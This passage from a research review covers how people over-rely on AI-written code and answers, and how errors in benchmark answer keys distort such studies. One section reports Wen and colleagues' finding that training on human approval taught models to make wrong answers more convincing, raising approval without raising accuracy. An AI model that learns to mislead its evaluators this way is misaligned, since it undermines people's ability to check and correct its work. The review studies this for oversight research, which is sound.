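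Copilot helped people get the code to work. All 44 programs for the encrypted connection worked, and people with Copilot finished in 14 minutes on average, compared with 26 without it. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot succeeded, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and they averaged 23 minutes, compared with 62.

Two reviewers checked the working and nearly working solutions against a list of known mistakes and found that no program was fully secure. The programs for the encrypted connection all did not check that the server's certificate belonged to the server they were contacting, so an attacker could pose as the server. Outdated or unspecified encryption standards were about as common with Copilot (18 of 22) as without it (19 of 22).

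The comparison on the Gmail task is slightly unfair to Copilot. The security review covered only working programs, so the people without AI whose code it included were probably the stronger programmers in their group. Any audit of only working code has this bias when AI helps more people produce working code.

After each task, developers rated their agreement with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". They disagreed in only 11 of the 88 responses, eight from people working without AI and three from people with Copilot, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Mousavi and colleagues counted only disagreement as recognising the problem, so a developer who chose the neutral option because they were unsure would count as not having noticed it.

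The developers might have gotten more secure code from Copilot by asking for it, but only two of the 44 deliberately raised security in their messages. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to review the code against good security practice. It corrected 13 of the 14 outdated or unspecified encryption standards and 42% of the missing certificate checks, but never mentioned three of the mistakes on the Gmail task. Like the models in sandwiching experiments, Copilot had some of the necessary knowledge but did not apply it when asked only for working code.

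In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 159 developers from Upwork. Participants built part of a small website where users register, log in and save links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. Two researchers gave each working solution up to five points, one for each common vulnerability it avoided.

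| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working solutions | 47 of 53 | 41 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average security score, out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Average self-rated security, out of 7 | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Stored passwords insecurely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Let other sites forge a user's requests | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Developers were too confident with or without AI. On average, they fell into about three of the five traps and still rated their security above 5 out of 7. A rating of 5 does not correspond to any particular number of flaws, so researchers cannot calculate a calibration error from these figures, but they can compare the groups. Developers with AI rated themselves only slightly higher than those without it, and they also scored slightly higher. AI seemed to give people unearned confidence in Perry and colleagues' experiment, but this study gives no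 sign of that effect.

Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini made no significant difference to security. A modest benefit is still quite possible, since the gap between the paid version and no AI fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.065). Participants worked remotely, and the researchers excluded seven people from the group without AI because they had used it anyway. If others did the same without saying so, the study would understate any effect.

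Gemini users were about half as likely to store passwords insecurely, but almost everyone in all three groups left the site open to forged requests, in which another website acts in the name of a logged-in user. Only four participants mentioned taking any measure against such attacks. An assistant may therefore help most with flaws that developers already know to ask about.

### Accepting a suggestion

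An audit of a finished program does not show how much its author relied on AI, because the program mixes the author's work with the AI's. Sandoval and colleagues used logs to trace the origin of 564 flaws in programs that students wrote with AI. The students introduced 63% of the flaws themselves, about the same as their 60% share of the code. In Asare and colleagues' study, people accepted 84% of Copilot's suggestions but edited them so freely that the researchers could not tell where each flaw came from.

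Sandoval and colleagues also measured something close to a deference baseline by having Codex models write 30 complete programs, keeping the first version of each function that compiled. Students with AI did slightly better than these programs on the 11 tests the students could see and slightly worse on the 43 hidden tests. The differences are too small to establish much, but they are what one would expect if students mostly fixed the failures they could see.

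Researchers can observe reliance directly by choosing the AI suggestions in advance and watching what people do with them. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 programmers ten minutes and five AI suggestions, all incorrect, for a function that finds the most common pair of letters in a string. If pairs tied, the function had to return the one that came first alphabetically.

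Three of the nine people with an ordinary editor submitted wrong code that they believed was right. One had not run it. Another relied on a comment at the top of a suggestion, which wrongly described the code as breaking ties alphabetically. The other eight people had an editor that continuously displayed the running program's values, and none of them made this mistake. The difference could easily be chance, so the display is only a promising idea.

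These programmers could have avoided the error by running the code on a suitable example, which takes less expertise than spotting an insecure encryption method. Two of the three ran a suggestion, and the supplied example contained a tie, but they did not notice it. Their competence gap came from limited attention and time, much as it did for the people who had five minutes to answer questions about a long story.

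### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Someone writing a program can replace a doubtful suggestion, test it again later or avoid the problem, while a reviewer has to say whether finished code is right. Reviewing is a narrower task, but it lets researchers measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately, because they can show reviewers code already known to be right or wrong.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, could review assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a function's result doesn't meet a stated condition. Developers could use AI-written assertions to check AI-written programs, but only if they can tell whether the assertions are right.

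Each participant saw ten functions, each with an assertion, and roughly half the assertions were wrong. An assertion is wrong if it raises an error on even one correct result. The answer key is therefore stronger than a security audit, because a single counterexample proves an assertion wrong.

For example, one function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, listing each number once. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it correctly returns a single 1, but the wrong assertion requires 1 to appear twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

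Overall, programmers correctly judged 74% of the right assertions and 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, and was no higher when their judgments were correct. They rejected wrong assertions about 1.9 times as often as right ones (49% against 26%). By the break-even rule, reviewing at that ratio improves on accepting everything only if the AI is right less than about 65% of the time. If 90% of the assertions had been right, these programmers would have judged about 71% correctly, compared with 90% for someone who accepted them all.

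Results varied widely between functions. On one called match_parens, programmers rejected both the wrong assertion and the right one 82% of the time. They seem to have found any assertion about that function suspicious. More experienced programmers were no more accurate than the others.

Before the experiment, Kaufman and colleagues registered a prediction that explanations would help. Most assertions came with a plain-English comment, and some comments were incomplete or wrong. Even comments that described the assertion exactly did not improve accuracy. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to lower accuracy than exact comments, and to higher confidence than no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). The programmer who trusted the comment about alphabetical order made a similar mistake.

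Programmers spent an average of 123 seconds on wrong assertions that they correctly rejected, compared with 97 seconds on wrong assertions that they accepted. On correct assertions, they took about the same time whether they judged them accurately or not. This doesn't show that more time would have helped the programmers who missed errors, since some of those who caught them may have taken longer because they had already found something odd and wanted to confirm it.

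### Reviewers and AI trained on human approval

Time limits are central to the experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's ratings. To test whether this training makes answers better or just makes people more likely to approve them, Wen and colleagues compared the same small models before and after it.

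The experiment had a reading half and a programming half. In the reading half, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a QuALITY question was correct. They could see the story and the model's answer and argument. In the programming half, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests. The answer key for each program was a hidden suite averaging 34 tests. In an earlier trial, evaluators had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

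During training, an automatic score stood in for human approval. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two such scores, one that imitated people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question and one based on the general preferences of chatbot users. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people's approval of their answers rose by 6 to 9 points on the reading questions and by 14 points on the programs.

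| | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, score specific to the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general score | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The first column of figures covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise is not due to a change in which questions it failed. With the task-specific score, people judging the trained model were wrong more than half the time on a two-option question, which is worse than chance.

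Programmers approved fewer wrong outputs than readers did, which suggests that being able to run the code helped. But the two groups differed in skill, time and type of question, so the comparison is rough. Only ten people judged the programs, and both models were small even for 2024, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current assistants. Still, approval rose here while accuracy hardly moved, which is a problem for anyone who measures progress by how often people approve an AI's work.

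Evaluators also rated their confidence that an output was correct, but the way they were paid makes those ratings hard to use. On the programs, evaluators who said they were completely certain earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong, while those who said 50% earned $2. Someone with no idea would therefore expect to earn $5 by claiming to be certain and only $2 by saying 50%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tried to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities.

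### Judging an analysis without reading the code

Many people who use AI to write code never look at the code. They ask a chatbot a question about a spreadsheet, and it writes a program, runs it and describes the result. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied people in marketing and sales who had no professional experience in programming or data science. Ten of them read AI analyses of a television company's sales data and listed any shortcomings they could find.

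The conditions favoured careful reading. The researchers edited the explanations so that they described the code accurately and in plain language. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes. Participants first had to restate the method in their own words, and the three who did best received a $6 bonus on top of $8 in base pay. Unlike the programmers who relied on a misleading comment, participants had explanations that matched the code, so they only had to decide whether the method made sense.

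The participants still missed serious flaws, and no flaw was caught by everyone. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried just $1,000. Only five of the ten participants noticed this, though noticing it required no knowledge of statistics.

In a second survey, with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu broke each explanation into numbered steps. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps now noticed the pricing flaw. Of the nine who also saw two alternatives to each step, only four did. Participants complained that the alternatives were too technical, but people who saw them found more flaws on four of the other tasks. With nine people per version, we can conclude only that clear steps probably help people notice obvious mistakes.

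Every analysis in the study contained at least one flaw, so Virk and Liu could measure which flaws participants missed but not how often participants would object to a sound analysis. That matters because some of the objections were mistaken. One participant, for example, wanted to use more data for testing the statistical model than for building it.

Participants struggled with more than unfamiliar vocabulary. When the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, most of them did not object, although anyone in marketing knows that people buy more televisions at certain times of year. They did not apply this knowledge, which would have settled the question, to an explanation written in someone else's technical terms.

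## When the answer key is wrong or disputed

A hidden test suite can reject a program that works, and two security auditors can disagree about the same code. If the answer key is wrong, researchers will label participants over-reliant for accepting a correct answer from the AI. Such mistakes did little harm in experiments where the AI was wrong on a quarter or half of the questions, because most disagreements between the AI and the key came from the AI's errors. As AI becomes more accurate, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of those disagreements.

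### What makes a key trustworthy

The best answer keys let someone who doubts an answer check it without trusting the author. Machine-checked proofs and counterexamples do this best, and a computation that anyone can run is nearly as good. The remaining risk is that the question was mistranslated into a formal statement, since a computer can check that a proof establishes the statement but not that the statement means what the question asked.

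A text that people can quote is the next most reliable basis for an answer key, because anyone who doubts an answer can read the text. Readers may still interpret it differently. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, advisers disputed some of the answers about stories they had read.

I would rank a panel's agreement third, a test suite fourth and one expert's answer last. Anyone can run a test suite, but whoever wrote the tests usually judges whether they match the task. A panel is better protected against one person's mistakes if its members answer separately.

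On GPQA, experts agreed with the answer key on 74% of questions after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes. On the other 26%, the key, the expert or both could be wrong. Suppose that the question writer and the expert are equally reliable, err independently, and choose at random among the three wrong options when they err. They would agree 74% of the time if each were right about 86% of the time, so the key would be wrong on about 14% of questions. The true figure is probably lower, because the writers chose their own questions and had time to work on them.

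On the same assumptions, if two more experts independently give the writer's answer, the chance that all three are wrong is about 1 in 2,000. But agreement protects only against mistakes that people make separately. Three doctors who learned the same outdated guideline will all give the same wrong answer.

Security audits like Perry and colleagues' also depend on agreement between raters. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading when nearly all the programs are insecure. Two raters who each marked 90% of programs insecure at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two raters agreed on 91% of such programs, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

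Disagreement between raters also sets a minimum for their error rate. If two raters disagree about whether a program is secure, one of them is wrong. Raters who disagree on 9% of programs must therefore be wrong on at least 4.5% on average. Adjudication can fix those cases, but not the ones in which both raters missed the same flaw.

### What audits have found

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature, using human reviewers and AI. It concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers had not required them to check the answers fully. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that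 it had vetted.

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, the exam's creators give lower estimates, with experts disagreeing with the key on 15.4% of questions overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to make a question disputed. Part of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how each group counted disagreement rather than from different opinions about the science. The creators also offered payments for reported errors and started HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam they can keep correcting.

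Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, published a larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Many of the revised questions had a correct answer but a faulty worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. Among the questions that failed the first check, about half the answers were valid.

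Some errors were plain. In one medical question, the key traced a complete paralysis of a nerve that moves the eye to the wrong part of the brain. Others look more like disputes about what the question meant. One question concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft words that the first accepts or rejects. It asked how often a model would accept its own drafts if it did both jobs. According to the original key, the answer was slightly less than always, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to always, which is true of the algorithm, but the original author could reply that the question was about real hardware.

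Even careful review can miss many errors. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that typically take a researcher several hours and sometimes days. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had a random sample reviewed again. The second review found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

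For code, the best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports. An AI has to change a program without seeing the tests used to score the change. The 500 tasks were selected from 1,699 after three software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, covering the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these 138 tasks.

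Most of the flawed tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct solution didn't need. In one task, the hidden tests called a function named *get_annotation*, which appeared nowhere in the description, so a working solution that used another name failed. Other tests were too broad. One task asked for a single fix to a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but its tests also covered two other faults that the description never mentioned.

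At least 16% of the 500 tasks (about 82) were therefore flawed, even if every task outside the audit was sound. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although it had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%. None of the experiments with human participants described so far used these tasks, but in one that did, a reviewer who approved a working program that such tests reject would count as over-reliant.

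*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025) audited the exam questions in MMLU, which Bowman and colleagues used for sandwiching. Zhai and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that errors in a benchmark can change how models rank. The errors may also have affected Bowman and colleagues' results. A good place to start checking the answer key would be the 16 or so questions on which their participants' combined vote was nearly certain but differed from the key.

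### How key errors distort the scores

Suppose an experiment has 1,000 two-option questions. The AI is right on 90% of them, the key is wrong on 8%, and their mistakes are independent. The AI and the key will disagree on 164 questions. The AI is wrong on 92 of these (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.92) and the key is wrong on 72 (1,000 × 0.90 × 0.08), so the key is at fault in 44% of the disagreements. Both are wrong on another eight questions, where they agree because there are only two options.

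If *a* is the AI's accuracy and *e* is the key's error rate, the share of disagreements in which the key is at fault is

*ae* / (*ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)).

| AI's true accuracy | AI's accuracy according to the key | Disagreements per 1,000 questions | Key at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75.2% | 248 | 26% |
| 90% | 83.6% | 164 | 44% |
| 95% | 87.8% | 122 | 62% |
| 98% | 90.3% | 97 | 81% |

When the AI is as accurate as the key, which here is 92%, half of the errors researchers count against it are errors in the key. Above that accuracy, most of them are. OpenAI's audit fits this pattern. It looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, and found that the tests or descriptions were at fault in most of them.

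The effect on reliance scores is large. Suppose a participant rejects 60% of the AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, so the true over-reliance rate is 40%. With the 90% AI, this person accepts about 37 of the 92 wrong answers and about 65 of the 72 right answers that the key marks wrong, which gives a measured over-reliance rate of 62%. With the 98% AI, the same participant's measured rate is 80%. This person is six times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but appears only about twice as likely with the 98% AI.

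Errors in the answer key distort comparisons between groups less than they distort absolute rates. With two options per question and key errors that are independent of people's mistakes, measured accuracy equals *e* + (1 − 2*e*) times true accuracy, where *e* is the share of questions on which the key is wrong. If *e* is 8%, a true difference of 10 points between two groups shows up as 8.4 points. So a finding that one kind of help beats another is safer than a finding that people over-rely 60% of the time.

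After the FrontierMath corrections, scores rose for every model but the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Zhai and colleagues report that seven models each gained between about 8 and 12 points on the whole exam after corrections, and none overtook another. Corrections will not always leave rankings similar. Researchers quoted by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warn that flawed benchmarks can make weaker models look better than stronger ones, which is likely if the errors fall mostly in subjects where one model is strong.

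Errors in the answer key also distort measures of calibration. Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or answer of some exam questions. On those questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 points to 28. Some of the gain probably came from clearer wording, but much of the apparent overconfidence was confidence in correct answers that were marked wrong under the old key. Participants who trusted the AI on such questions would look overconfident for the same reason.

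An AI may give the same wrong answer as the key if that answer was online long enough for the AI to learn it in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 programming tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. In a reliance experiment, an AI that had memorised a wrong key would look accurate, and researchers would count a participant who correctly rejected its answer as under-reliant.

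### How selecting hard questions selects errors

Many question sets keep only questions that AI models failed. This filter tends to collect questions with wrong answer keys, because an AI that answers them correctly is marked wrong. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper in the journal *Nature*, reports that people made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and that about 13,000 questions stumped the AI and went on to human review. If the key was wrong in 4% of attempts and all of those questions passed the filter, they would make up 2,800 of the 13,000, or 22%. The 70,000 probably include several versions of some questions, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how an ordinary rate of mistakes by experts could lead to error rates like those the auditors found.

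The human reviewers then had to remove the bad questions, and they cut the 13,000 to 2,500. This was difficult because a subtle mistake and a really hard question look alike to someone with only a few minutes to check. The prizes may have made this worse, since they went up to $5,000 for a question and only questions the AI failed could win.

GPQA Diamond has a second filter with the opposite effect, which keeps a question only if both experts who checked it agreed with its writer. This removes most independent mistakes in the answer key, but also many good questions. If each expert is right 86% of the time, both will be right on about 74% of questions with a correct key. The 26% that are removed are probably harder than average.

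When researchers keep only the questions that most non-experts fail, the share of wrong keys rises slightly again, because a non-expert who finds the true answer to a question with a wrong key is marked wrong. The effect could be considerable if researchers don't also require experts to agree.

The questions that pass both filters have answers that the profession agrees on and outsiders don't know. On many questions that people take to a lawyer or doctor, a second professional might well give different advice. Bean and colleagues' scenarios also leave out such questions, since three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed. An AI trained on what experts have written will probably do best where experts agree, so experiments with filtered questions may overstate how far people should trust it where experts disagree.

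### Remedies and what they cost

The most obvious remedy is to have a second expert solve the problem without seeing the key. An expert who sees the key first is in much the same position as a participant deciding whether to believe an AI's answer. The expert knows more but can still miss the mistake in a plausible solution. This may partly explain why repeat reviews of FrontierMath found errors in 5% of problems and a full audit found them in 42%, although the audit also had help from AI. Solving the original 350 problems afresh, at eight hours each, would take 2,800 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and no one mathematician knows all the branches they cover.

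When experts disagree, someone has to settle the answer. Zhai and colleagues had two outside teams independently propose repairs to each faulty question, then had their own experts choose between the proposals or combine them. OpenAI's audit needed at least 828 separate reviews for 138 tasks. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians spent two days refereeing AI answers to ten research questions, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. If they all worked both days, that averages six days of expert time per question.

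Adjudication also leaves some questions open. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought reviewers could check the results objectively. About three-quarters of the engineering and humanities questions that failed the first check still had uncertain answers. Expert answers in these subjects depend more on convention or interpretation, and an answer key for a reliance experiment would be least reliable there.

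It takes less work to have experts review only the questions on which the AI and the key disagree, and then score everyone again. In the example with the 90% AI, experts would review 164 questions instead of 1,000. If they judged every one correctly, the AI's measured accuracy would rise from 83.6% to 90.8%. This is slightly too high because the experts would not review the eight questions on which the AI and the key made the same mistake. The bias is small if the AI's mistakes are independent of the key's, but could be large if the AI learned its answers from the same sources as the key's author.

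Researchers can rescore answers against a corrected key only if the wrong key didn't influence those answers. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the answer after every question, so they learned to distrust good advice wherever the key was wrong. Researchers who give no feedback can correct the key years later if they kept every answer and confidence rating.

AI can now find many of the errors. An AI review of FrontierMath flagged about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid even before people had checked them. A model's confidence may also offer a clue. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with faulty wording, every model they tested became more confident, by about 2 to 11 points on average. That change is too small to identify a bad question by itself, but it could help reviewers decide where to look first.

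Using AI to correct an answer key is risky if the key is then used to measure how far people should trust AI. Zhai and colleagues treated repeated failure by several strong models as a reason to recheck a question, but did not treat agreement among models as proof that an answer was correct. Even so, a review focused on questions the models fail will mostly find errors that lowered the models' scores. The models also proposed some of the corrections, though human experts made the final decisions, so part of the rise in scores could come from the key moving towards the answers models tend to give. An experiment on reliance should at least use different models to advise participants and to audit the key, and have a person confirm each error using a source, a calculation or a counterexample.

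Finally, researchers can report their results twice, once with all the questions and once without the doubtful ones. If people over-rely about as much in both versions, key errors are unlikely to explain the finding. However, removing questions shrinks the sample. Someone who used only the 668 exam questions that Zhai and colleagues accepted unchanged would lose 73% of the set. The problem is worse in experiments like Recchia and colleagues' study of GPT-3.5, where each participant saw only one wrong answer.

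The people who decide which questions are doubtful must not know what the AI answered. If they called a question doubtful whenever the AI and the key disagreed, they would remove all 164 disagreements. The AI would then appear to be right on every remaining question, and the researchers would have no wrong answers to use in measuring over-reliance.

### When experts cannot settle the dispute

All of these remedies depend on someone being able to tell who is right. Zhang and colleagues, who studied novices using several AI models on biology problems, write that "even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate LLM performance". Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) makes a related point. It calls the usual kind of reasoning test, a written task that is easy to grade and that an expert can do in a few hours, obsolete and gives GPQA as the classic example.

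Experts can usefully judge answers they could not have produced. A mathematician may be able to follow a proof that would have taken years to find, and a programmer can run a stranger's code. The most reliable answer keys for testing a stronger AI are therefore those that don't require an expert to know the answer in advance, such as a machine-checked proof, a counterexample or a passage that anyone can read.

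Much of medicine, law and science offers nothing of that kind when someone needs advice. A panel can still vote, but if the AI is right more often than the panel, most disagreements between them will be the panel's mistakes, and the members can't tell which ones. If they read the AI's reasoning to find out, they must decide whether to believe an adviser that knows more than they do, which is what the experiment set out to study in its participants.

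## How confidence forms when no answer is ever revealed

An expert reading an AI's reasoning and a patient reading its advice about a headache must both decide how confident to be, though they may never learn whether the AI was right. They can only look for signs, such as whether the answer reads well, gives reasons or matches what another AI says. A sign is useful only if it is more common among right answers than wrong ones. Otherwise it raises people's confidence without making them more accurate.

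People can be well calibrated if they know only an AI's average accuracy, but to discriminate between its right and wrong answers, they need signs that differ from one answer to the next.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested several of these signs on 308 people. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question they saw one reply from "Theta", a fictional AI that was right half the time, and they never learned whether Theta's answer or their own was right. Replies included an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. People could open the links but could not search the web.

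The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI:

| Reply | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| All three | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, and more confident, whether the answer was right or wrong. Taken alone, the five-point rise in agreement with wrong answers could be chance, but it fits a good deal of earlier research. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. About two-thirds wanted to after a bare answer, compared with 28% after an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong.

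Adding sources was the only change that lowered agreement with wrong answers and raised it with right ones, but the improvement was small. With sources alone, people rejected 32% of wrong answers and 27% of right ones, a ratio of about 1.2. By the break-even rule, this beats accepting every answer only if the AI is right less than about 54% of the time.

Links help most when people open them, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who ignored the links, though those who opened links may simply have been more careful. Every link in the experiment was real and relevant. Chatbots don't always provide such links, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could make a reply look more trustworthy than it is. Even good sources raised people's confidence in their final answers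 when the AI was wrong, much as web research did in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment.

Contradictions were a better sign of error, but they were rare. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. The explanation about Brazil answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which means Brazil has roughly half the continent's people. People agreed with 70% of the contradictory explanations and 83% of the other explanations for wrong answers. This gap may partly reflect which questions happened to produce contradictions.

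Kim and colleagues did not vary fluency or length, and kept every explanation to one paragraph. Better evidence comes from *AI, Take the Wheel*, in which teams of experienced trivia players saw answers and explanations from two AIs. The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations, including length and readability. Neither was among the best predictors of whether an answer was right or whether the players chose it. Players tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or echoed the question's wording. Right answers more often came with explanations that a language model rated as coherent and showing a good grasp of the question. The use of specific evidence was the only feature that ranked high in predicting both the players' choices and the right answers.

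Fluency probably can't help people much in telling right answers from wrong ones, because current chatbots write well either way. Wen and colleagues also found that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

### The AI's stated confidence

AI advice can also come with a stated level of confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. People answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that said it was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answers. The AI was right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles, its stated confidence matched its accuracy, meaning it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. The stated confidence was reversed on seven puzzles and moderate on the other five.

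Advice raised accuracy by 20 points when its confidence labels were fitting (high on the AI's right answers, low on its wrong ones) and by 2 points when the labels were reversed. People who started with a wrong answer and received right advice usually switched if the AI claimed high confidence and usually kept their own answer if it claimed low confidence. Fregosi and colleagues call the labels calibrated and miscalibrated, but they varied something closer to discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may account for some of the gap.

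Nobody told participants which confidence labels to believe, and they seem to have noticed only slightly when the labels were reversed. On a usefulness scale from 1 to 4, they rated advice with fitting labels 2.21 on average and advice with reversed labels 2.09. They rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. The AI's stated confidence affected ratings about five times as much as whether that confidence was justified.

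How informative stated confidence is therefore depends on the AI, and users can't see how informative a given AI's confidence is. When the trivia teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* disagreed with an AI, its confidence score gave almost no indication of who was right. The few decisions that players based on confidence scores were right 52% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing an AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, as one would expect if only some of the scores in those experiments were informative.

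### Asking again, or asking another AI

People can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. Going by Jain and colleagues' figures, their fact-checking AI was right on about 92% of sentences when its 50 verdicts mostly agreed and on 60.5% when they did not. The researchers tested this by machine and did not study people who asked again themselves.

It matters that the runs were separate, because asking again within one conversation can give false reassurance if the chatbot sticks to its mistake, as Bowman and colleagues' assistant tended to. Challenging a chatbot can mislead in the opposite way. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that models often change their answers when a user objects, so a reversal may show only that the user objected.

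Agreement between two AIs is stronger evidence that an answer is right when their errors are independent. Suppose each AI is right on 80% of four-option questions. If they err independently and pick at random among the wrong options, they will agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on the same wrong answer about 1% of the time, so an answer they share is 98% likely to be right. If they always make the same mistakes, an answer they share is only 80% likely to be right. Someone who never sees the correct answers can't tell which case applies.

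The trivia players relied most on agreement, which was the basis for 55% of their decisions after seeing the AIs' answers, compared with 4% for explanations. Agreement was clearly a strong sign that an answer was right in this tournament, where contestants had built 16 different AI systems. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that players who followed the AIs' agreement were always right, but that can't hold for every question, because the paper also describes teams that dropped a correct answer when both AIs agreed on a wrong one.

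An AI's agreement with one's own opinion is more misleading. When a team began with a wrong answer and one AI gave the same answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer about 60% of the time. People differ in how often their prior beliefs are right. Trivia players who went by their own knowledge were right 92% of the time. But when Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a trial group could answer, people agreed with wrong answers presented alone more often than with right ones. Their hunches tended to be wrong, and an AI that gave the same answer seemed to confirm them.

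### Guessing one's own score

People who use an AI for a whole test have to turn these impressions into an estimate of how well they did. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) gave people 20 logical-reasoning problems from the American law-school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. In the second of two experiments, 245 people solved an average of 13.3 problems but guessed that they had solved 17.1, even though they had been promised a bonus for accurate guesses.

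The same experiment included 207 people who worked without AI. On average, they guessed that they had solved 13.6 problems, but they had solved 9.7. Both groups therefore overestimated their scores by just under four problems, and AI raised the scores and the guesses by about the same amount. AI users had seemed more biased in the first experiment, but it compared them with people from an older study. The second experiment is better evidence because it had its own comparison group, and it showed no sign that AI made the overestimate worse.

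The AI users may have been wrong mainly about how good ChatGPT was. People in the first experiment guessed that it would score about 16.5 out of 20 by itself, and after working through twenty problems with it, they raised the guess to 17.7. It averaged 13.65. Both guesses are rough, because the spread of answers shows that some people entered impossible scores above 20. But they are close to the 16.5 that people guessed for their own scores, and 59% of participants described high trust in the AI, often copying in the question and accepting the answer.

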